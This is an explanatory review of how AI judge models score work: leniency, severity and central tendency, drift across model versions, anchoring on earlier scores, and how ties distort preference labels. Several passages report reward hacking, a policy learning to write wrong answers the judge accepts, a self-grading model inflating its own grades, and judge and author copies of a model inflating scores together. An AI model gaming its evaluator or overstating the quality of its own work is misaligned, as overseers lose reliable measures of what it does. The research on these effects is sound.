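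| Judge | Brazilian essays | English essays (average of four sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.5 | −16.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7 | −17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 |

Llama 3.3 70B was lenient on the Brazilian essays and severe on the English ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about equally severe on both. The two collections differ in language, scoring guide, type of essay and human markers, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these mattered. But the scoring guide can clearly affect severity. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Brazilian essays instead of five separate ones, some judges became harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.8 standard deviations.

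Rewriting the English instructions also changed the judges' order of severity considerably, though rewriting the Portuguese ones left it nearly the same. Severity even differed between versions of the same model. Calling a model a harsh judge therefore means little without naming the task, the instructions and the version.

Model leniency also depends on the task in computer science exams. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and a machine learning exam taken by 1,038. Pairs of people had already graded both exams. With neutral instructions, 15 of 17 open-weight models gave too many marks on the machine learning exam. On the computer vision exam, some of the 17 gave too many and others too few.

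### Weak work too high, strong work too low

On the Brazilian essays, the 12 judges scored an average of 88 points below the reference, but this average combines errors in opposite directions. Their scores were 62 points too high on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points too low on the strongest fifth. If these figures are right, the judges compress the scale, and adding the same number of points to every score would not correct it.

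Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, which would appear even with a perfect judge. Human scores depend partly on luck, and many of the essays with the highest scores had a generous marker. A perfect judge would score those essays lower and so look severe on the best work. It would also look lenient on the worst work, because many of the lowest scores came from harsh markers.

Sunkavalli checked for it with the English essays, each of which had two human scores. Sunkavalli used the first score to classify each essay as weak or strong, then compared the judge's score with the second. A generous first marker had no influence on the second score, so luck could no longer create the pattern.

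The compression persisted on two of the four sets, where all 11 judges became harsher as the essays got better. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, made up of long narratives, the typical judge became more lenient as the essays got better. Compression is therefore real but depends on the task. The figures for the Brazilian essays are probably too large, because each essay had only one human score.

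*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites two other studies of student work that found similar patterns. In one, machine marks clustered in the middle of the scale. In the other, a model was more lenient than instructors on weak psychology essays and harsher on strong ones.

Medical scoring provides an example of central tendency. In the clock drawing test, which doctors use to screen for dementia, a patient draws a clock showing a given time. Scores range from 0 (unrecognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had four models score 597 drawings. Human raters had placed about 100 of these at each level.

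OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with 92% of its scores within one point of the human score, but it was usually wrong at the ends of the scale. Of the 100 drawings that deserved a 5, it gave 22 a 5 and 60 a 4. Of the 97 that deserved a 0, it gave 57 a 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of the 100 best drawings. This is the reverse of a ceiling effect, since the judges hardly used the top score, but like a ceiling effect, it loses information about the best work.

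Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, because a wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 5 can only be too low. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller image model on scored clock drawings, and it faces the same limit. 25.6% of its scores were too close to the middle, compared with 34.0% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 therefore tends more strongly towards the middle, but the difference is smaller than the errors at the ends of the scale suggest.

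GPT-5's scores fit better with a model that could not reliably tell a 4 from a 5 than with Zhang and colleagues' view that it can recognize extreme cases but avoids extreme scores. As evidence for their view, they point out that it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, so it was willing to use the top score. But it gave 5s slightly more often to drawings that deserved a 4 than to drawings that deserved a 5. A cautious rater who could recognize the best drawings would give few 5s, and most would go to those drawings.

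When the prompt included 30 scored drawings as examples, five for each level, the share of the best drawings that received a 5 rose from 22% to 52%. The share of the worst drawings that received a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical language from the prompt to test whether it was making GPT-5 cautious. The scores became less accurate, and only 5% of the best drawings received a 5.

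### Which causes researchers have tested

The best-supported explanation for lenient judges is that they have no objective standard to apply. Rilke and Sliwka's three studies fit this explanation, since leniency largely disappeared once the model had objective results. But the studies also differed in other ways, such as the kind of work and whether the prompt described the group's results.

Habibullah and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Graders normally received a reference solution with each exam question. On the computer vision exam, removing it changed Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model, from slightly severe to lenient. The model gave 1.78 marks too few out of 35 with the solution and 3.30 too many without it.

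A model solution can also make a grader too strict. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 7.35 marks too few with the solution, and its average error fell by 3.12 marks without it. On the machine learning exam, removing the solution made almost no difference to this model. Having a solution does not prevent leniency either, since all 15 models that were too generous on that exam had one. The essay judges also had scoring guides, and most were severe. Lacking a standard can make judges lenient, but it does not explain why judges with a standard differ so much.

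Another explanation is that the judge sees one piece of work at a time and has nothing to compare it with. Rilke and Sliwka tested this by having the model rate people individually and in groups.

| Work rated | Change in average rating, five at a time instead of one | Spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, ordinary labels | +0.21 | wider |
| Executives, scale based on fifths | +0.11 | wider |
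| Applications, ordinary labels | −0.27 | wider |
| Applications, scale based on fifths | −0.49 | wider |

Comparison widened the spread of ratings every time. It also made the ratings of applications more accurate, but it made the ratings of executives more lenient. Raters judged the typists accurately one at a time. There is therefore good evidence that judging work in isolation compresses scores, but it is doubtful that isolation causes leniency.

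Coarse scales, a third possible cause of leniency, offer only a few whole numbers. This creates ties, but it does not explain why a judge's errors tend to be generous. A judge that can only accept or reject has the coarsest possible scale, and it could just as easily err by rejecting too much.

Longer scales have not clearly improved agreement between people and models. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively, where 1 is perfect. The raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the experiment tested the range of the scale, not the effect of allowing only whole numbers.

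*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found that models' ratings of summaries depended heavily on the range of scores in the prompt. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judge models have built-in scoring tendencies, including a tendency to give a score of 4. A judge that favors 4 would look lenient on a scale from 1 to 5 and severe on a scale from 1 to 10.

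Instructions can also make model judges extremely severe. Habibullah and colleagues told graders to award the minimum defensible score and never to give partial credit for code that did not run correctly. On the computer vision exam, this raised the average error of 14 of the 17 open-weight models to 8 marks or more out of 35, and three of them gave almost every student zero. Calling the grader "harsh" without those two rules had little effect in the three models tested. On the machine learning exam, the same rules made seven models more accurate, because the added severity offset their leniency.

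Nobody has directly tested whether the language in models' training text explains these patterns. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that people tend to write positively about business leaders and avoid very negative judgments, and that models learn to do the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central tendency may come from a later stage, RLHF. People who rate model answers may avoid extreme scores, and training on their ratings could pass the habit on.

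Ho and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-35B before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and found that the two versions judged research proposals similarly. This suggests that the leniency was there before the later training, as Rilke and Sliwka's explanation would predict. But the comparison covers only one model family and one task, and it does not show that positive language caused the leniency. The explanation also fits poorly with the essay results, in which models trained on large amounts of ordinary human writing were harsher than human markers. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text with different amounts of praise, then have them rate the same work.

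## How a model judge's standard changes

A model judge's standard can change when developers replace the judge with a newer version, train it, give it work from newer models, or leave earlier scores in its prompt. Work of the same quality may then receive a different score. The judge does not tire or mellow during a long session as a person might, because its weights stay the same until someone changes them.

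### When a new version replaces the judge

Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same 977 Brazilian essays. The table shows how far each judge's average score was from the human average, on a 1,000-point scale. The last column gives agreement with the human scores, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count for more than small ones.

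| Older and newer judge | Distance from human average | Change (+ is more lenient) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

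(Rounding explains the one-point discrepancies.) All five changes were larger than chance would produce. They had no common direction, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more generous in one update and 133 points harsher in the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a year would see its average fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if its students wrote as well as before.

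Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with human scores stays the same. That prediction failed, because agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs, rising when the newer judge moved closer to the human average and falling when it moved away. The Llama judges also fit this pattern. They moved 71 points, from about 30 above the human average to about 40 below it, so they ended about as far from the average as they started, and their agreement hardly changed. Monitoring only agreement would have missed this shift.

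All these judges ran on Amazon's servers, where a provider can change the software around a model as well as the model itself. The audit therefore measured the service a customer receives, and changes to the weights alone may not explain the shifts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. It used three pairs of open models with fixed weights, so the exact version of each judge was known. Each pair scored the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a small set of test proposals, but by only 0.11 on a larger pool, which could be due to chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 was more lenient on average than version 3.1, but it gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, so its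 average is not very informative.

Zhang and Yang use a small model to separate these cases. In simplified form:

score = *g*(*w*₁ × soundness + *w*₂ × evidence + *w*₃ × novelty + *b*)

Here *b* is an offset like the one in the simple rater model, the *w*s are the weights the judge gives to each criterion, and *g* is a rising curve that turns the total into a score. If only *b* changes, every proposal's score moves in the same direction and the ranking stays the same. If the weights change, a sound but unoriginal proposal may outrank a novel but shaky one that used to score higher. If *g* flattens, proposals of different quality get the same score. A developer can convert old scores to the new standard if only *b* has changed, but no conversion can restore a changed ranking or distinctions that the new judge no longer makes.

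The Qwen update mostly changed the offset of the scores. Even so, 37% of the proposals in its top 30% changed, though some of that turnover may be random variation between runs. For Mistral, 59% changed.

Mistral-Small 3.2 could still detect differences between proposals. It wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it separated flawed proposals from clean ones better than version 3.1 did. The model lost this information when it turned its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and on code reviews the model's scores still separated good from bad. A developer could therefore test a new judge on one task, find nothing wrong, and get useless scores on another.

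A shift in a judge's standard can also be an improvement. The older Qwen judge scored clean proposals too low, and the older Gemma judge scored flawed ones too high. The newer version of each separated clean from flawed proposals much better. Greater knowledge does not seem to explain the changed standards, because giving both versions of a judge the same background facts hardly narrowed the gap between them.

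Updating a judge does not reliably make it more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of four sizes and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of human judgments. The only clear gain was from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next smallest, on two of the four sets. Yang, Hou and Yang measured accuracy and bias but not severity.

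Editing the prompt can have the same effect as replacing the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to distinguish changes in a judge from changes in the system it evaluates. It simulated a harsher judge by keeping the same model and instructing it to choose the lower score whenever two scores seemed equally justified.

### When the judge stays the same and the work changes

A judge's errors depend on what it is judging. If a new model makes mistakes that are harder to spot, the same judge with the same prompt will accept more of them.

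For a judge that accepts or rejects work, the true-positive rate is the share of successful work it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed work it accepts. The Youden index is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and it measures how well the judge tells success from failure. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts successful and failed work at the same rate.

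Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured these rates for 35 coding agents, most of them built by connecting different language models to the same simple program. Each agent tried to fix 250 real software problems by writing patches (changes to the code), and automated tests determined whether each patch worked. The weakest agent solved 20.0% of the problems and the strongest 77.6%. The judges saw the problem and the patch but not the tests.

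| Judge | False-positive rate, median agent | Range across agents | True-positive rate, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 77.8% |

Part of the range could come from agents failing on different problems, so Li compared failed patches for the same problem. The judges still accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often. The correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' readiness to accept its failures averaged 0.82, and their acceptance rate for failed patches was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful patches, but the increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling success from failure when the agent was stronger.

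The pattern was even stronger, at 0.94, among eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent. Li used the same 250 problems, so the result extends the finding to another agent but not to other tasks.

These results look like leniency drift without any change in the judge, but faulty tests could also explain them. If overly specific tests often reject correct patches from strong agents, the judges are right to accept those patches. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, compare a sample of the disputed patches with the maintainers' own solutions. It agreed with the judges on 41 of 175 patches that had failed the tests, a large share, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Test errors therefore do not seem to explain the trend, although no human has checked the patches yet.

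Another possibility is that a strong agent's failures are nearly right. The judge had to decide whether the patch solved the problem, so a near miss should still count as a failure, but the judge could overlook it more easily. If near misses explained the pattern, we might expect judges to accept failures more often on problems that many other agents had solved. They did so in a separate set of web-browsing tasks, but on the coding problems they accepted failures less often when many other agents had solved the problem, by 38 to 48 points. Nobody knows yet why judges accept stronger agents' failures more often.

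The agents' own reports do not seem to be responsible either, although Sun and colleagues' judges of computer-using agents relied heavily on such reports. Li randomly added the agent's final message to some of the patches, and this had no clear effect on how often judges accepted failures. The two findings are compatible, because a short message attached to a patch influences a judge less than a full account of a task.

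A fixed judge can also be too severe on the better agent. In a simulated shop, a customer service agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 71.1% of attempts and one based on GPT-4o on 62.0%, as measured by the final state of the shop's database. But GPT-6 Sol judged GPT-4o to be 17.8 points better. Claude often used a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's written policy forbids but the database check does not test for. GPT-6 Sol cited that rule in almost a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations. Its prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy, so it was not clearly wrong, but it was applying a stricter standard than the database check.

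### Why an old correction can increase the error

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. Li breaks the error in that comparison into two parts. Let *p* be a version's true success rate and *J* the judge's Youden index for that version. Then:

share accepted = false-positive rate + *J* × *p*

error in the comparison = δ − (1 − *J*ₒₗ𝒹) × (*p*ₙₑ𝓌 − *p*ₒₗ𝒹)

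δ = change in true-positive rate × *p*ₙₑ𝓌 + change in false-positive rate × (1 − *p*ₙₑ𝓌)

The first part of the error, δ, comes from judging the two versions by different standards, and it can make an improvement look larger or smaller. The second part is shrinkage. An imperfect judge mistakes some successes for failures or some failures for successes, which makes a real improvement look smaller.

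Suppose the old version succeeds on 50% of tasks and the new one on 54%. The judge accepts 90% of both versions' successes, but 50% of the old version's failures and 60% of the new one's. It therefore accepts 70% of the old version's work and 76.2% of the new version's. The measured improvement is 6.2 points, but the true improvement is 4. The changed standard added 4.6 points and shrinkage removed 2.4, leaving an error of 2.2.

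A careful developer might try to correct for the judge's errors. People have already checked the old version's work, so the developer knows that the judge's rates for it were 90% and 50%, and assumes that they still apply. The usual correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the share accepted and divides by *J*:

estimated success rate = (76.2% − 50%) ÷ 0.4 = 65.5%

The new version now appears to have improved by 15.5 points, and the error has grown from 2.2 points to 11.5. The correction removed the shrinkage, but it also divided δ by 0.4, which made it 2.5 times as large. In the uncorrected comparison, the shrinkage had partly offset δ.

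Li tried this correction on 20 pairs of old and new coding agents with each of the three judges. It raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5 and increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The judges were poor at telling success from failure, with typical Youden indices between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied δ by roughly three to five.

Part of the increase in error came from dividing by a small number, which magnifies ordinary sampling error, rather than from a changing standard. When Li simulated judges whose standard did not depend on the agent, the correction made their average error about 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times for the real judges. The size of the effect is uncertain because in about a quarter of the random resamples used to estimate it, at least one judge's index was zero or negative and the correction failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, which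 judged only part of the data because of an outage, the error rose much less, from 3.5 points to 5.2.

Even without a correction, the three judges overstated the improvement in new versions by 2.8 points on average. When the developers of one agent moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a configuration that included more reasoning effort, the share of problems solved fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's judgments showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's results showed a clear improvement where the test results were inconclusive. Some of those improvements may be real, since the tests' best estimate was also positive in six of the eight.

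A developer cannot detect this problem by rescoring a fixed set of old answers, a common way to monitor a judge, because neither the judge nor those answers have changed. To detect it, the developer has to check some of the new version's answers.

### When developers train the judge with the policy

In reinforcement learning, the answers a judge grades keep changing because every update to the policy changes its output. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a study of robot-control and driving models, found that a judge inside the training loop was reliable on the data used to fit it but became less reliable as training moved the policy away from that data.

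Training can also teach a policy to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small language model answered school math problems and received rewards from a judge based on the same model. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When the researchers instead rewarded answers that matched the known answer, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose slightly.

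One response is to train the judge as well, so that it keeps up with the policy. The difficulty is finding something to train it on. An early attempt, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), used the model's own opinion of its judgments. It built on "self-rewarding" training, in which one model both writes answers and scores them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and each round of training went as follows:

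1. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt.
2. It judged every answer 11 times on a scale of 5, and the average became the answer's score.
3. High-scoring and low-scoring answers formed pairs, which trained the model to write better answers.
4. For the answer whose 11 scores varied most, the model compared pairs of its own judgments and chose the more accurate one. In this role the model was the "meta-judge".
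5. The winning and losing judgments formed further pairs, which trained the model to judge.

When two judgments gave the same answer different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on these choices would teach the model to give higher scores, and nothing in the procedure counteracted this.

After two rounds of training, the judge's average score for answers from the original, untrained model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7. The same model wrote the answers each time, so better answers cannot explain the increase. This is a clear case of leniency drift, and it left the average less than 0.3 points below the top of the scale.

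Although the judge's scores drifted upward, its agreement with GPT-4 about which of two answers was better rose from 51% to 57% over four rounds, where 50% is chance. The judge had also started giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers, and these fractional scores preserved some distinctions near the top of the scale. The trained model's answers also improved. After an adjustment for length, they beat a stronger model's answers in 39.4% of comparisons, up from 22.9%. But the researchers reported that the drift towards high scores made it harder for the judge to tell answers apart, and they trained only the answering, not the judging, in the last two rounds.

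The leniency did not come from the model rewarding its own answers. Only the order of the seven answers mattered for that part of the training, so the model would have gained nothing by raising all their scores equally. The incentive to inflate scores is much stronger when the score itself is the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a model that writes an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward. The model can get the maximum reward by always giving itself a 1, however bad its answers are, whereas grading imperfect answers honestly would get it less. The paper reports this grade inflation in its experiments.

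Later work on self-rewarding has mostly tried to make training depend less on the judge's own scores. *J-Zero* (2026) still trains the judge along with the policy, but requires training labels that do not depend on the judge's own signals. The system therefore has to determine which answer is better from how it produced them. This stops the meta-judge's leniency from feeding back into the judge, but does not by itself prevent a ceiling effect. *J-Zero* warns that the judge could stop improving at the policy's current level and fail to recognize anything better, and it adds a second kind of training pair to prevent this.

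*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a version of self-rewarding without a five-point scale. The reward for an answer is the log of the probability the model assigns to it, and training uses the exact difference between two rewards. This preserves small differences, but it rewards answers the model is already likely to give, which may not be good ones. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instead trains a model's different internal ways of scoring answers to agree. Like human raters, they could agree and still all be too lenient.

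Other researchers revise the judge using information from outside it. *EvoRS* (2026) examines the policy's latest answers and their rewards for signs that the reward system no longer fits, then tests revisions before adopting them. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes VeriFine, a system that edits the judge's scoring criteria when the policy stops improving and asks human experts to settle disagreements. On questions about driving, this raised the judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.55 to 0.85, and the policy trained with the revised judge also scored higher. Of these approaches, consulting people has the best chance of correcting leniency because it gives the judge a standard that the model did not produce. However, the higher correlation does not show that VeriFine corrected leniency.

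### When the judge sees earlier scores or drafts

Many AI systems send a rejected answer back for revision and then judge it again. If the earlier score is still in the prompt, it may influence the new one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight models and 20 fixed texts, including summaries, stories and pieces of code. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a 4 was a pass.

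Some prompts contained only the text and the scoring criteria. Others also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers had chosen that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about quality, but they did not tell the judges this. The table shows the effect of adding this history, based on about 185,000 valid evaluations across all versions of the prompt.

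| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges became more severe. The change for Llama 3.1 8B and the small increases in pass rate could be due to chance. Scores fell partly because of the experiment's design. Every earlier score was a fail, while the texts were of moderate to good quality, so a judge whose scores shifted towards the earlier score would usually give lower ones. The experiment did not test whether an earlier score of 5 would make judges more lenient.

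On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 seemed to respond more to the fact that the text had failed before than to how badly it had failed. Its average score was 5.00 without any history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave the attempt number and earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, so the judges may not have been averaging it with their own opinion. On one summary, higher earlier scores led to higher new ones, so the pattern does not hold for every text.

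Warning the judge does not work reliably. On that summary, the history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points, compared with 0.46 when the prompt told the judge to ignore earlier scores and 0.63 when it told the judge to assess each criterion step by step. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 checked whether marketing messages followed the rules. A wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that developers should leave out irrelevant history where they can.

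Seeing earlier drafts had the opposite effect in an older experiment. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, while another acted as judge, scoring each draft from 1 to 10 and suggesting changes. Human readers later scored the same drafts, and nobody read more than one draft from the same sequence.

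The judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then rose far above the human ones. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The researchers then gave the drafts and the same scoring guide to another copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The model was therefore lenient only when it had taken part in the rewriting.

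In one sample sequence, about a student who leads a speaking team, the marks for detail were both generous and unstable. The first rewrite mostly replaced words, changing "I said to myself" to "I muttered to myself", for example, but the mark rose from 5 to 8. The second added little more than two general sentences about leadership, and the mark rose to 9. The next draft was unchanged, but the mark fell to 7.

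The model's scores were clearly higher than human scores only when the judge and the author had seen the same history, and the gap grew when that history was longer. A judge that had seen earlier drafts was not clearly lenient if the author had seen a different number of them. This counts against the explanation that a judge simply expects improvement when it sees that the author has followed its advice. Pan and colleagues suggest that the shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the scoring guide in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly values. With only 23 essays in each condition, a smaller effect in the other conditions could have gone unnoticed. GPT-4 also scored its rewrites higher than human readers did, but by less, and the human scores for its later drafts rose.

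### Which changes favor leniency

A judge most clearly becomes more lenient when it is trained on its own preferred judgments or shares a conversation with the author of the work it grades, although each result rests on one or two older models. A fixed judge usually becomes more lenient as the models it evaluates improve, but it can be harsher on the better model if it enforces a rule that the measure of success ignores. Replacing the judge can make grading more lenient or harsher. Showing a judge an earlier score could in principle also shift its grading either way, but researchers have so far tested only low scores. A developer can therefore expect leniency to build up in a system that trains its own judge without outside checks, but has to measure the effect of each new judge separately.

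## What ties do to preference labels and reward models

Most preference training needs a winner and a loser in each pair of answers. If a lenient judge gives both answers a 5, the pair has no winner, and the developer has to decide what to do with it. That decision affects the difference between the reward model's scores for a good answer and an excellent one.

### From scores to pairs

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs from scores of 0 to 9 that a model judge gave each answer separately. The higher-scoring answer in each pair is "chosen" and the lower-scoring one is "rejected". Two answers that both score 9 can't be labeled this way, so a developer can drop them, pick a winner by coin flip, or record a tie.

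They used the pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. With score differences held equal, pairs whose better answer scored 8 or 9 worked best. The resulting model averaged 9.4 points more across benchmarks than one trained on pairs whose better answer scored 6 or less. These high-scoring pairs are the first to become ties when a judge grows lenient. A judge two points more generous would give a 9 to both answers in a 9-and-7 pair. Some of the benefit may have come from the high quality of the chosen answers rather than from the contrast within each pair.

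Direct comparisons can also produce ties, even when raters have no tie option, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments, each between −3 and 3, and rounded the result, so −1, −1 and 1 became 0. They left the 22% of pairs that rounded to 0 out of training. These ties reflect disagreement between raters, who may each have seen a real difference.

### The reward gap behind a win rate

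In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is:

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))

Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small across all pairs:

loss = −log σ(*r*chosen − *r*rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer is far ahead, 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and large when the rejected answer is ahead. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 90 prefer A. Ninety labels then push the gap up and ten push it down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a label pushes less as the model becomes more confident of it, so the 90 labels weaken as the gap grows while the ten strengthen. The two sides balance when the predicted win rate is 0.90. With natural logarithms, the gap is then:

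gap = log(win rate ÷ (1 − win rate)) = log(0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 2.20

Now suppose the judge ties on 70% of these comparisons and the developer flips a coin for each tie. A wins 90% of the untied comparisons and half of the tied ones:

observed win rate = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.62

gap = log(0.62 ÷ 0.38) = 0.49

The reward model still ranks A above B, but the gap between their scores is less than a quarter of what it should be, which can slow the policy's training. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer has the same average effect as breaking ties at random, but adds no noise.

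Dropping the ties keeps the win rate at 0.90 and the gap at 2.20 if ties are unrelated to which answer is better. But it also discards 70% of the labels, so a developer who wants 30,000 usable comparisons has to pay for 100,000.

Whether a tie counts as half a win for each item or is dropped makes little difference if the tied items really are equal. *RENEW* (2026) compared the two methods for models that predict what will happen in simple games and puzzles, where two predictions tied only if they were equally accurate. It found small differences, some favoring one method and some the other.

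In preference data, ties are rarely spread evenly. Under a ceiling effect, they fall on prompts where both answers are strong. After the developer drops them, most of the remaining pairs contain a weak answer, so the reward model is trained on few pairs that compare a good answer with an excellent one. Human ties also cluster, but because the chatbots being compared are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. Leaving out the ties made some of the smallest differences between chatbots look larger.

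### How often judges tie

A tie rate of 70% is high but plausible. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 model judges score pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. GPT-4's preference in each pair was already known. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge gave GPT-4's preferred answer the higher score. Tie-tolerant agreement also counts equal scores, so subtracting strict agreement from it gives the tie rate. All figures are percentages.

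| Judge | Strict, 1–5 scale | Tie-tolerant, 1–5 scale | Ties, 1–5 scale | Ties, 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 | 85.9 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4 | 91.6 | 62.2 | 39.7 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 20.6 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 30.7 |
| Selene 8B | 23.3 | 82.2 | 58.9 | 45.0 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 29.1 | 86.2 | 57.1 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7 | 87.5 | 51.8 | 44.2 |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.8 | 91.3 | 51.5 | 43.6 |
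| Qwen3 32B | 37.1 | 88.5 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.9 | 88.0 | 47.1 | 30.9 |
| Selene 70B | 50.0 | 93.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 75.3 | 42.8 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1 | 92.6 | 42.5 | 27.1 |

Many of these ties were near the top of the 10-point scale. The preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. Some ties may have been correct, since GPT-4 could have preferred one of two equally good answers.

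The longer scale reduced ties for every judge, but the extra distinctions were often no better than guesses. InternLM's ties fell by 35 points, while its correct choices rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, about what random guessing would produce. Llama 3 70B did better, with correct choices rising by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3. If a developer settled all remaining ties by coin flip, moving to the longer scale would change a judge's agreement with GPT-4 by between −0.9 and +3.4 points.

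More recent judges also tie often. *IdeaReward* (2026) tested 21 systems that score research ideas, and those limited to whole numbers often tied on more than 40–60% of pairs. Reward models that produce decimals tied far less. (Developers can also extract finer scores from a judge's internal probabilities.)

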